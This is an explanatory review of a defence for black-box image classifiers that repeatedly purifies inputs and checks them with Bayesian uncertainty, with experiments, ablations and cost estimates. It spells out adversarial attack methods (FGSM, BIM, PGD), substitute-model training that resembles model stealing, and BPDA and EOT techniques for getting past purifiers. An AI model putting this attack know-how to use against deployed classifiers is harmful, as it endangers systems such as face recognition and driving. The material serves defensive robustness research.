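# Repeated input purification checked by Bayesian uncertainty as a defence against adversarial examples

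## Adversarial examples, purification and the missing label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as a type of traffic sign or the name of a person. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. One family of defences tries to undo the change before the picture reaches the classifier. In *Defending Black Box Facial Recognition Classifiers Against Adversarial Attacks*, Theagarajan and Bhanu (2020) use several cleaning models to rewrite a suspicious image and a Bayesian neural network (one with a probability distribution over its weights instead of single values) to measure uncertainty about the result. The system repeats this cycle until it accepts or rejects the image. Theagarajan and Bhanu (2021) extended the method from faces to six datasets in *Privacy Preserving Defense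 For Black Box Classifiers Against On-Line Adversarial Attacks*.

### How a small change misleads a classifier

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, altered it by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and a leading network of the time then labelled it a gibbon. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed altered images on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier. In one demonstration, reproduced in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a phone app recognised a clean printout of a washing machine but labelled the altered one a safe.

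Researchers fix in advance how much an attacker may change an image. The usual limit, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon), is the largest change allowed to any one pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Image files normally store this range as 256 levels, numbered 0 to 255, so ε = 0.05 allows a shift of about 13 levels and ε = 0.1 about 26. The attacker may change every pixel by up to this amount.

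There is no agreed point at which a budget becomes too large. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer, because people see such changes as faint noise, if they notice them at all. Theagarajan and Bhanu go higher, saying that an attack is likely to fool a human observer at budgets from 0.05 to 0.2 (51 levels). Somewhere above that range, the test stops making sense. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

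Three attacks recur in this literature, and all use the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. Its gradient with respect to the image shows, for each pixel, whether brightening or darkening would raise the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss, whereas training changes the weights to lower it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

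$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the loss. The method is cheap and fairly crude. According to *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), its designers wanted speed, and it makes no attempt to find the smallest change that works.

Kurakin and colleagues' basic iterative method (BIM) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each. It also clips every pixel back into the permitted range around its original value:

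$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_n + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_n, y))\}$$

Each step moved each pixel by one level, and the rule for the number of steps gives 16 steps for a budget of 13 levels.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) also takes several steps and after each one projects the image back to the nearest permitted image. When the limit is a per-pixel budget, that projection is the same operation as BIM's clipping. Unlike BIM, the version that Mądry and colleagues used starts from a random point inside the budget, and an attacker can run it again from other starting points. Some authors call the iterative form of FGSM "PGD" as well. Theagarajan and Bhanu call their first attack IFGSM, for iterative FGSM, but their formula takes a step of the full ε and has no clipping, so it looks closer to plain FGSM than to BIM.

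A pixel with the value 120 and a budget of 13 levels may end anywhere from 107 to 133. If the gradient points towards a brighter value, FGSM moves the pixel to 133 in one step. BIM moves it to 121, then 122, and may start lowering it at 128 if the recomputed gradient has changed sign by then. PGD might start at a random value of 111 and increase it in steps of 4. The sixth step would bring it to 135, and the projection would return it to 133.

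A shift of 13 levels in one pixel has little effect by itself, but Goodfellow and colleagues explain the damage by the way such shifts add up. Suppose a part of the network computes a weighted sum of its $n$ inputs, with weights of average size $m$. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by $\epsilon m n$, which rises with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays fixed. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 inputs), with every weight of size 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the sum grows by 3.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically move it by about 0.14. This is why an adversarial change does far more harm than ordinary noise of equal or greater strength.

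The wrong answers also tend to be confident. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM examples made with a very large perturbation budget of 0.25, and its average confidence in those errors was 97.6%. A defence that flagged only low-confidence answers would have missed most of them.

### What the attacker knows

To compute a model's gradients, an attacker needs its architecture and weights. An attack with this access is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as with a classifier that runs on a company's servers. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, still uses this division, with separate headings for white-box evasion, black-box evasion and transferability.

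Transferability makes black-box attacks practical. An image that fools one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and different training data. An attacker can therefore mount a transfer attack by training a substitute model on the protected classifier's outputs, computing gradients on the substitute, and sending the resulting images to the protected classifier.

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a defence that the attacker knows about. An attacker might have full knowledge of the classifier without knowing that any defence protects it. Against the purification loop, an adaptive attacker would look for a change that produces the wrong class and keeps the uncertainty low enough to pass the check. Theagarajan and Bhanu state this objective in the 2021 paper and test it. Their main results, however, assume that the attacker sees only the final class, not the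 purifiers or the uncertainty check, and they openly describe this as security through obscurity. There is reason to be wary of that assumption, because *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, a 2019 paper, reports that later work had found significant flaws in most published defences.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a system still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It depends heavily on the attack, as Mądry and colleagues' results show. They trained a network on adversarial examples made from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and then attacked the network in several ways with a budget of 8 levels.

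| Attack | Model that supplied the gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

Accuracy under attack ranges from 45.8% to 86.0%, although the network and the budget are the same in every row. A transfer attack from a badly matched substitute model barely lowers accuracy. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound, since a better attack may lower it, and high accuracy against transferred images can result from a poor substitute as easily as from a good defence.

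### Cleaning, detecting and refusing

Theagarajan and Bhanu sort existing defences into four kinds. A defender can change the training data (usually by adding adversarial examples), change the model, put a separate module in front of it, or detect adversarial inputs and reject them. The first two require access to the classifier or its training data. In their setting the defender has neither and, like a customer, sees only the top class for each image, without probabilities. That leaves the front-end module and the detector, which allow three responses to a suspicious input.

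Purification alters the image to try to remove the adversarial change, and the user still gets an answer. The purifier is usually a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like and moves the input towards them. It may remove too little of the adversarial change, or smooth away a detail needed to identify the correct class.

Detection only determines whether an input is adversarial. Even a perfect detector would not identify what the picture shows, and real detectors miss some adversarial inputs and flag some clean ones.

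Rejection means declining to classify an input, and its usefulness depends on what happens next. A face-recognition gate can send a rejected traveller to a human officer, whereas a car that declines to read a road sign keeps moving without knowing what the sign says. Theagarajan and Bhanu name both biometrics and autonomous driving among their intended uses, though the option to reject is much more useful in biometrics.

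### The missing label

In the laboratory, it is easy to check whether purification worked. Kurakin and colleagues used a measure they called the destruction rate. They took images that the classifier had identified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, applied a transformation such as printing and photographing them, and counted how many returned to the correct class. This calculation requires the true class of every image, which a test set supplies.

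A system in use has no such list of correct labels. Suppose a classifier labels a camera's picture of a road sign "speed limit" before purification and "stop" after it. The purifier may have removed an attack, or it may have ruined a good picture. If the label is "speed limit" both times, the picture may have been unaltered from the start, or an attack may have survived purification. In each case, both explanations produce the same outputs. Without the correct label, researchers also can't compute accuracy, their usual measure of a purifier, for this image.

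Theagarajan and Bhanu call this a foundational problem for online applications. Most purifiers are what they term single-step defences, which process the image once and give no indication of how much of the adversarial change remains. The operator has to assume that the output is clean because the purifier worked well on an earlier labelled dataset. Running the purifier again does not help much by itself, because the operator still cannot tell when to stop.

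They propose using a measurement in place of the missing label. The Bayesian network assesses each image before and after cleaning, and fixed thresholds on its uncertainty determine whether the image goes to the classifier, is cleaned again or, after a set number of rounds, is rejected. In the 2020 paper, from a workshop of the main computer-vision conference, they tested this on MS-Celeb, a collection of celebrity photographs. In the 2021 paper, published in a journal of the IEEE, the engineering society, they kept the faces and added clothing, German traffic signs, vehicles seen by road cameras, and two sets of everyday objects. The 2021 paper also contains a mathematical argument that purification has a limit, three ways to build the defender's own substitute model, and the experiments with attackers who know parts of the defence. The central claim of both papers is that the loop can consistently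 detect adversarial examples and then purify or reject them.

The claim holds only if low uncertainty after cleaning shows that an input is safe to classify. It would have to show both that no effective adversarial change remains and that the protected classifier will now give the right answer. The second does not follow from the first, because classifiers also make mistakes on untouched images, and even a perfect purifier would leave those mistakes in place. In the 2021 experiments, the protected classifier was right on 96.45% of clean traffic signs, but its first guess was right on only 46.79% of clean images from Tiny-ImageNet, the harder of the two object sets.

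The first part is harder to settle because the uncertainty comes from a different network than the one being protected. When Theagarajan and Bhanu compared combinations of purifiers, some gave lower uncertainty than others but also lower accuracy. They attribute this to the two networks having learned slightly different features, so that an image that is adversarial for the Bayesian network need not be adversarial for the classifier. They expect this to affect only a very small share of images, those near the boundary between two classes, though they give no count. In the case they describe, the check flags an image that the classifier would have handled correctly, which is fairly harmless. But because of the same mismatch, an image that still fools the classifier may produce low uncertainty in the Bayesian network, and the loop would then accept it.

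## The loop from input to acceptance or rejection

The uncertainty check compares two measures of uncertainty from the Bayesian network with separate thresholds that Theagarajan and Bhanu set. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the network's weights. To measure it, the system draws several sets of weights from the network's distribution, runs the image through the network with each set, and computes how much the predictions differ. Aleatoric uncertainty is uncertainty that the model attributes to the data, which would remain even if the weights were known exactly.

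### The algorithm

The system allows at most M rounds of cleaning. In the 2021 experiments M is 3 or 4, depending on the dataset. Each image goes through these steps:

1. Set the round count to 0.
2. Measure the image's aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty with the Bayesian network.
3. If neither value exceeds its threshold, send the image to the protected classifier, return the class it gives, and stop.
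4. If the round count has reached M, reject the image and stop.
5. Otherwise, give the image to every purifier separately, average their outputs pixel by pixel, add 1 to the round count, and go back to step 2 with the averaged image.

An image is accepted only if both uncertainty values are low. If it passes the first check, it reaches the classifier unaltered, so the purifiers cannot damage it. Otherwise, the purifiers all process the same image in parallel, and any further round starts from the average of their outputs. Theagarajan and Bhanu hope that averaging will remove adversarial changes that some of the purifiers missed.

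The system caps the number of rounds for security as well as speed. Some images are so heavily altered that cleaning never brings their uncertainty below the thresholds. Without a cap, an attacker could send such an image and keep the system cleaning it forever.

The protected classifier takes no part until an image has passed. It then gives one answer, and no later step examines that answer.

### Two outcomes from the face experiments

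The 2021 paper gives average uncertainties for celebrity faces after cleaning. In one test, Theagarajan and Bhanu attacked the faces with PGD at ε = 0.1, then cleaned them with either three purifiers together or one of the three, PixelDefend, alone. They used thresholds of 0.0572 for aleatoric uncertainty and 0.0620 for epistemic uncertainty, with M = 4.

| Cleaned with | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Next step for an image with these values |
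|---|---|---|---|
| Three purifiers | 0.0535 | 0.0529 | Accept |
| PixelDefend alone | 0.0606 | 0.0618 | Clean again, or reject after round 4 |

Both values in the first pair are below their thresholds, so an image with those values goes to the protected classifier. In the second pair, the epistemic value is just under its threshold, but the aleatoric value is too high, which is enough to prevent acceptance.

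These numbers are averages over many faces, so individual images can exceed the threshold even when the average is below it. Theagarajan and Bhanu report a spread for each average, which is 0.0068 for the aleatoric value of 0.0535. If that spread is the standard deviation between images and the values follow a bell curve, about 29% of the faces cleaned by all three purifiers would still fail on aleatoric uncertainty alone.

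### What a round costs

Each cleaning round runs every purifier once and then repeats the check. With K purifiers and S sets of weights per check, a round takes K + S model evaluations. An image that goes through r rounds needs (r + 1)S + rK evaluations, because the first check comes before any cleaning. If the image passes, running the protected classifier adds one more.

The 2021 paper does not give S a value. If S is 10 and the system uses the three purifiers that appear in most of the paper's results, an image that passes at once needs 11 evaluations, compared with 1 for the unprotected classifier. An image that passes after one round needs 24, and one rejected after three rounds needs 49. On a system that receives mostly ordinary images, the first check accounts for most of the evaluations. A smaller S would reduce their number but make the uncertainty estimates noisier.

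Counting a purifier as one evaluation may understate the computation. One of the purifiers, *ShieldNets* (Theagarajan, Chen and colleagues, 2019), is built on a generative model called PixelCNN. Theagarajan's doctoral thesis, *Increasing the Robustness of Deep Learning Models Using Generative Networks* (2020), describes drawing ten cleaned versions of each image from this model. If the loop keeps that setting, a round takes 22 evaluations instead of 13, and a rejection after three rounds requires 76.

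Theagarajan and Bhanu mention a variant that needs less computation because it drops the check and cleans every image M times. With the same illustrative numbers and one evaluation per purifier, every image would take 10 evaluations. But the system would also clean unaltered images, and it could no longer reject images that remain badly damaged. They consider this acceptable only where mistakes do little harm. A single check after the last round would let the system reject images again and bring the total to 20 evaluations per image.

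### What each side can see

The main results depend on three assumptions:

- The protected classifier returns only its top class, without probabilities.
- Neither the attacker nor the defender knows the classifier's architecture, its weights or its entire training set.
- The attacker never sees the outputs of the uncertainty check or the purifiers, only the classifier's final answer.

Theagarajan and Bhanu justify these assumptions on privacy grounds. Attackers have been able to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data, and nobody can take back personal information once it has leaked. A company that runs a face classifier therefore has reason to withhold the classifier's weights and training photographs even from the people it hires to defend the classifier.

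The word "entire" in the second assumption matters because in some of the experiments the defender holds a quarter or half of the training images. Theagarajan and Bhanu also assume that the classifier's weights stay fixed after training. If the owner kept updating the classifier, the defender would have to keep rebuilding the parts of the defence that imitate it.

The third assumption is the hardest to maintain in practice. A rejection is itself an output of the check, since it shows the sender that at least one uncertainty value was still too high after M rounds. Response times may reveal more, because an image that needs three rounds takes longer than one that passes immediately. An operator can hide this difference by delaying the faster responses, but the sender will still see any rejection.

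Newer work on purification still tests against attackers who know nothing of the defence, but not only against them. *FlowPure* (2025) gives results for attackers who are unaware of the purifier, a setting it describes as realistic, and for attackers who know the defence fully. It also explores detecting adversarial images without a separate Bayesian network. Its purifier moves an image along a path towards a clean version, and the system can flag the image if the initial velocity is above a threshold.

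### Why the defender needs a substitute model

The assumptions leave the defender with very little information. Theagarajan and Bhanu need adversarial examples to train purifiers and set thresholds, and the attacks they use to generate them need gradients. A classifier that returns only a class name doesn't provide gradients. The Bayesian network also needs labelled training images, ideally with the labels the protected classifier would give.

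Theagarajan and Bhanu train a substitute model through knowledge distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher) from its answers. The defender sends images to the protected classifier, records the class it returns for each, and trains the student on these pairs of images and labels. The defender then trains the Bayesian network on the same pairs, fits the whole defence to the student, and afterwards places it in front of the protected classifier.

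Distillation often uses the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the top class alone. For example, probabilities of 60% for "cat" and 35% for "dog" show that the picture also looks somewhat like a dog. A defender who has only the top class needs many more answers from the teacher. The three distillation schemes differ in where the images come from, which depends on how much the defender knows.

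**KD-1** is for a defender who knows the class names and has either 25% or 50% of the real training images in each class. The defender trains a generative adversarial network (a model that learns to produce new images resembling its training images) on those images and uses the protected classifier to label the generated ones. The real and generated images together make a training set as large as the original. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so a defender with 25% of them adds 3,750 generated images per class, or 37,500 in all.

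On CIFAR-10, a student trained only on a quarter of the real images correctly classified 58.16% of test images. Adding the generated images raised this to 85.79%, and starting from half of the real images instead of a quarter raised it only a little further, to 88.42%.

**KD-2** requires no training images. The defender knows the class names and the general subject, such as vehicles on roads, and collects public pictures of those classes. The defender then labels the pictures with the protected classifier instead of using the class names, because a good imitation should repeat the classifier's mistakes, such as labelling a van as a truck. Theagarajan and Bhanu cite earlier work in which students matched their teachers better when trained on the teacher's labels than on human ones.

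They tested this scheme on MIO-TCD, a set of road-camera pictures of vehicles, and on Tiny-ImageNet. With MIO-TCD, they trained the teacher on one of its two parts and took the student's pictures from the other. With Tiny-ImageNet, they took the student's pictures from the full ImageNet. This second test is weaker because Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet, so the student probably saw some of the teacher's training pictures.

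**KD-3** assumes the defender knows the least, only the subject matter and the number of classes. This might happen with a face-recognition system whose list of people is secret. Theagarajan and Bhanu trained a teacher to recognise 100 celebrities from MS-Celeb, then showed it the faces of other celebrities. The teacher had to label each face as one of the original 100 people, and the student learned from 3,000 of these mislabelled faces per class.

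The student identified the 100 celebrities correctly in 74.58% of test images, where random guessing would give about 1%, even though it had not trained on pictures of any of them (except through labelling errors in the dataset). Theagarajan and Bhanu's explanation is that the teacher always gives the same answer to the same face, so over many faces its answers show which features it associates with each person.

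All three schemes depend on access to the protected classifier. The face experiment needed at least 300,000 answers, which could be expensive or forbidden on a commercial service. Theagarajan and Bhanu also suggest slowing attackers down by limiting how often anyone may query the system. The operator would have to exempt the defender from that limit. The schemes closely resemble an attack, because an attacker builds a substitute in much the same way. In *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks*, Nayak, Khatri and colleagues (2024) train a substitute starting from generated data and call the method "model stealing".

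### How good the imitation is

Theagarajan and Bhanu tested each student against its teacher on untouched images. They also repeated KD-2 and KD-3 with half of the teacher's training images added to the student's training set.

| Dataset | Scheme | Teacher accuracy | Student, less data from the teacher's training set | Student, more data from the teacher's training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | KD-1 | 93.51% | 89.67% (a quarter) | 91.63% (half) |
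| CIFAR-10 | KD-1 | 95.31% | 85.79% (a quarter) | 88.42% (half) |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | KD-1 | 96.45% | 90.34% (a quarter) | 91.79% (half) |
| MIO-TCD | KD-2 | 94.68% | 84.51% (none added) | 89.04% (half) |
| Tiny-ImageNet | KD-2 | 46.79% | 40.85% (none added) | 41.33% (half) |
| MS-Celeb | KD-3 | 90.32% | 74.58% (none added) | 76.40% (half) |

Every student is less accurate than its teacher, and the gap is widest for faces, where the defender knows least. For this defence, it would be more useful to know how often teacher and student give the same answer, right or wrong, but the accuracies only put limits on how often they disagree. On MS-Celeb, they must disagree on at least 15.7% of the test images, because the teacher is right and the student wrong on at least that many. The maximum is 35.1%, which would occur if the two never made a mistake on the same image. For CIFAR-10 with a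 quarter of the training images, the limits are 9.5% and 18.9%.

Those limits are for ordinary pictures, and the two networks may disagree more often on attacked ones. The protected classifier also has a different architecture, ResNet, from the student and the Bayesian network, which use an older design called VGG.

In most of the tests, the attacker, like the defender, had to build a substitute for the protected classifier, and Theagarajan and Bhanu gave both substitutes the same architecture and training data. They present this as fair because both sides then know the same amount. But the defence therefore faced attacks from a model very similar to the one it was fitted to, so we can't tell from these tests how it would handle an attacker with a better imitation of the protected classifier.

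The gap probably affects the purifiers less than the check, because what they learn about ordinary images depends little on which classifier comes afterwards. The MIO-TCD results fit this view. Adding half of the teacher's training images improved the student by 4.5 percentage points, but the full defence gained only about 1.5 points against the IFGSM attack at ε = 0.1. Even that gain may have had another cause, because the extra images were also used to train the rest of the defence.

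The uncertainty check depends more directly on the imitation. Its Bayesian network learns from the protected classifier's labels, and its thresholds come from attacks on the student, so the check never measures how the protected classifier responds to an altered image. A defender could look for disagreements by sending some of the altered images to the protected classifier and comparing its predictions with the student's. The second assumption allows this comparison, which requires only the top class, but the loop does not include it.

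## The purifiers and what averaging them adds

Theagarajan and Bhanu used four published defences as the purifiers in the loop. They trained each one separately, so a defender can add or drop a purifier without rebuilding the rest. All four rely on the idea that ordinary pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels, and that an adversarial change tends to push a picture out of that part. Each purifier uses a different method to move the picture back.

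### How each purifier cleans an image

*MagNet* (Meng and Chen, 2017) uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to copy its input to its output through a simpler internal representation. That representation cannot hold every combination of pixel values, so the network has to rely on regularities in its training pictures. Training uses only unaltered pictures and minimises the average squared difference between a picture $x$ and its copy $AE(x)$, $\|x - AE(x)\|_2^2$. Given an altered picture, the autoencoder should output a similar ordinary one, without most of the alteration.

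The original MagNet also had detectors. According to *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018), the detectors reject inputs with large changes, and the autoencoder repairs the small changes that get past them. One detector measures how much the autoencoder's copy differs from the input. Another compares the classifier's probabilities for the input and the copy, which would be impossible in the loop's setting because the protected classifier returns only its top class. The loop uses MagNet for cleaning and the Bayesian network for detection.

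PixelDefend, like ShieldNets, uses a PixelCNN, which goes through an image row by row and gives each possible value of a pixel a probability that depends on the pixels before it. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the whole image:

$$p(x) = \prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) found that the PixelCNN typically scored adversarial images several orders of magnitude lower than ordinary ones, even though it had no information about the attacks or the classifier. Their purifier goes through the pixels in the same order and replaces each with the most probable value within a fixed distance of the original, given the pixels it has already cleaned.

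If a pixel has the value 120 and the permitted distance is 16 levels, PixelDefend can choose any value from 104 to 136. If the PixelCNN gives its highest probability to 90, PixelDefend chooses the most probable value within that range instead. This procedure may not find the most probable image overall, but an exact search would take far too much computation.

Song and colleagues set the permitted distance somewhat above the size of the attack they expect, because a smaller distance may leave part of the attack in place and a larger one may change what the picture shows. Undoing a change of 26 levels in a single pass requires a distance of at least 26, which is also enough to erase faint detail. Repeating the purification allows a smaller distance per round, because each round measures the distance from the image it receives, not from the original input.

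ShieldNets gives a probability distribution over cleaned images and draws from it, so two runs on the same input can give slightly different results. PixelDefend, as published, always takes the most probable value, so its result is the same each time. The 2021 paper writes a purifier as a distribution $\pi(x' \mid x + \delta)$, the probability of producing the cleaned image $x'$ from a picture $x$ with an adversarial change $\delta$. A good purifier puts most of this probability on images that are close to the original and that the classifier labels correctly.

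Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018), in *Defense-GAN*, replace the input altogether. They train a generator $G$, which turns a list of numbers $z$ into an image, on unaltered pictures. For each input, the defence searches for the list whose image comes closest,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and sends $G(z^*)$ to the classifier. An adversarial change can survive only if the generator is able to reproduce it. Unfortunately, the same goes for every genuine detail of the picture.

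This may be why Defense-GAN plays a small part in the 2021 results. Theagarajan and Bhanu list it as one of their four purifiers, but in the main paper they report results with it only on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing. For the other datasets, they report results with MagNet, PixelDefend and ShieldNets.

### The case for averaging

Theagarajan and Bhanu argue that a change that gets past one purifier may not get past another, because each purifier's parameters are trained independently. They also expect averaging to remove leftover high-frequency noise, which varies rapidly from one pixel to the next. Finally, they suggest that averaging stops a deterministic purifier from getting stuck on an image it no longer improves.

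In the linear example from the first section, an adversarial change raised a weighted sum inside the classifier by 3.9. Suppose the classifier's answer becomes wrong once the sum rises by more than 2. If one of three purifiers leaves the whole change in place and the other two remove it completely, averaging their outputs leaves a third of the change, so the sum rises by 1.3 and the classifier is right. If two purifiers fail and one succeeds, the sum rises by 2.6 and the classifier is wrong, although it would have been right with the successful purifier alone.

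The benefit therefore depends on how similar the leftover changes are. If the leftovers from $K$ purifiers all have variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair has correlation $\rho$, the leftover in the average has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With three purifiers and no correlation, the typical size of the leftover falls to 58% of its original value. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 93%, and adding more purifiers with the same correlation could not bring it below 89%.

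This formula treats the leftovers as random, which favours the defence, because an attacker who knows the purifiers can search for a change that they all leave in place. Theagarajan and Bhanu also do not report how often the purifiers fail on the same images, even for attackers who don't know the purifiers, though this would have tested their argument directly.

### What the ablation found

An ablation study removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. Theagarajan and Bhanu ran one on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.05. In the table, M, P, S and D stand for MagNet, PixelDefend, ShieldNets and Defense-GAN.

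| Dataset | Purifiers | Accuracy under IFGSM | Accuracy under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | M + P + D | 84.33 ± 4.01% | 88.07 ± 3.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | M + S + D | 86.83 ± 4.44% | 89.68 ± 3.44% |
| Fashion-MNIST | P + S + D | 85.09 ± 5.07% | 87.45 ± 4.03% |
| Fashion-MNIST | M + P + S | 87.35 ± 3.24% | 88.19 ± 3.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | All four | 87.94 ± 4.51% | 89.32 ± 3.35% |
| CIFAR-10 | M + P | 75.08 ± 4.49% | 75.66 ± 3.57% |
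| CIFAR-10 | M + S | 77.23 ± 4.05% | 77.91 ± 3.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | P + S | 74.37 ± 3.64% | 78.27 ± 3.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | M + P + S | 77.86 ± 3.87% | 78.91 ± 3.28% |

On CIFAR-10 under IFGSM, three purifiers scored 77.86% and the best pair scored 77.23%. The difference is 63 images out of 10,000, and the error bars are about 4 percentage points. Under BIM, adding the third purifier to the best pair raised the score by 0.64 points. On Fashion-MNIST, all four together scored 0.59 points higher than the best three under IFGSM and 0.36 points lower under BIM.

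The error bars may overstate the uncertainty about these differences. Theagarajan and Bhanu repeated the experiments with different random selections of training images, and much of the variation probably comes from some selections being better than others. If every combination used the same selections, a good selection would raise all the scores together, and a difference of half a point might be consistent across repetitions. Checking this requires the differences within each repetition, which they do not report.

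ShieldNets seems to matter most. Removing it from the full set lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 3.6 points in the four comparisons, and removing MagNet lowered it by 0.6 to 3.5. Removing PixelDefend lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 points and once raised it slightly, so a defender who wanted to save computation could probably drop PixelDefend with little loss.

The main results on the four datasets other than CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST show what averaging adds to a single purifier, because Theagarajan and Bhanu also ran MagNet, PixelDefend and ShieldNets alone inside the same loop. The ablation doesn't show this, because it starts with pairs on CIFAR-10 and triples on Fashion-MNIST. On German traffic signs under IFGSM at ε = 0.1, with a quarter of the training images available to the defender, the undefended classifier scored 28.93%. ShieldNets alone raised this by 57 points to 86.19%, and using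 all three purifiers together added another 3 points, for a score of 89.26%.

In all 36 comparisons from those datasets, the three-purifier average beat the best single purifier, by 0.3 to 4.3 points, with a mean of 1.7. The comparisons share images and trained models, so they are far from independent, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. It is also somewhat surprising, since the average includes PixelDefend, the weakest of the three in every comparison.

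The advantage of averaging shrinks as the attack grows, possibly because larger changes are more likely to defeat all the purifiers at once. In Theagarajan and Bhanu's tests on the vehicle and face datasets, the average beat the best single purifier by 2.2 points at an attack budget of ε = 0.05 and by 0.9 at ε = 0.1.

These results also don't show that the variety of purifiers caused the gain. Averaging several outputs smooths an image whatever produced them, so three separately trained copies of ShieldNets might have done just as well. Testing them would have taken the same amount of computation and separated the effect of variety from that of averaging.

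### Attacking through a purifier

The attacks so far were computed without the purifiers. An attacker who knows a purifier $g$ can treat it and the classifier $f$ as one model and look for a change to the input that still fools $f$ after purification. The attacker then needs the gradient of the loss through both parts, and some purifiers make this gradient useless or unstable.

If a purifier rounds every pixel to the nearest multiple of 16, a tiny change in the input usually leaves the output exactly the same. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack gets no direction from it and fails. This failure is little evidence of whether adversarial examples exist, because larger changes still alter the output and some of them still fool the classifier. PixelDefend has a similar problem, because its choice of the most probable value stays constant and then jumps.

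Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with this by using the real purifier to compute the output and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. The simplest substitute assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged, which is roughly true if cleaning alters the picture only slightly:

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned image. The direction is approximate, but over many steps it can be good enough for the attack to succeed.

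Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If a purifier gives a different output on each run, a change that succeeds against one output may fail against the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over several runs,

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(f(g(x; \omega_k)), y)$$

where $\omega_k$ stands for the random numbers used in run $k$. The average favours changes that work against most outputs. It multiplies the cost of the attack by about $K$, but the attacker pays this cost only while preparing the image.

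The two techniques can be combined, but neither guarantees a strong attack. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used BPDA with EOT to prepare adversarial images and tested them on several purifiers. The attack succeeded on about 80% of images cleaned with either of two simple smoothing filters, but on only 15.8% of those cleaned by DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. Wang and colleagues explain that diffusion purifiers noticeably change even clean images, which breaks BPDA's assumption that the output equals the input. When they instead computed the gradient through a lightweight diffusion purifier, success against DiffPure rose to 63.6%, so testing with only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the defence.

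Averaging does not block either technique. An average of several purifiers is itself a purifier, and its gradient is the average of their gradients. An attacker can approximate the members that have no useful gradient and average over repeated runs of the random ones. Theagarajan and Bhanu argue that PixelDefend and ShieldNets make the ensemble probabilistic and therefore much slower to attack. This is reasonable for ShieldNets, but the published PixelDefend algorithm contains no random step.

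### How the single purifiers fared

Against attackers who knew the classifier but not MagNet, MagNet kept accuracy on handwritten digits above 99% under nine of ten attacks. When Meng and Chen also gave the attacker the parameters of MagNet's autoencoder, every adversarial example succeeded. They concluded that defending against such an attacker would be very difficult and proposed an intermediate assumption, a grey-box attacker who knows that MagNet is in use but doesn't know its parameters.

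To make those parameters hard to guess, they trained several autoencoders and used one chosen at random. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains, the training penalised similarity between the autoencoders, because choosing at random among near-identical ones would add no protection. Accuracy under a strong attack rose from 0 to 80%.

Carlini and Wagner refuted the grey-box claim that same year. In *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017), they defeated MagNet with only slightly larger changes than an undefended classifier required. They relied on transferability. An attacker can train similar autoencoders, find images that fool them, and expect those images to fool the hidden autoencoders too.

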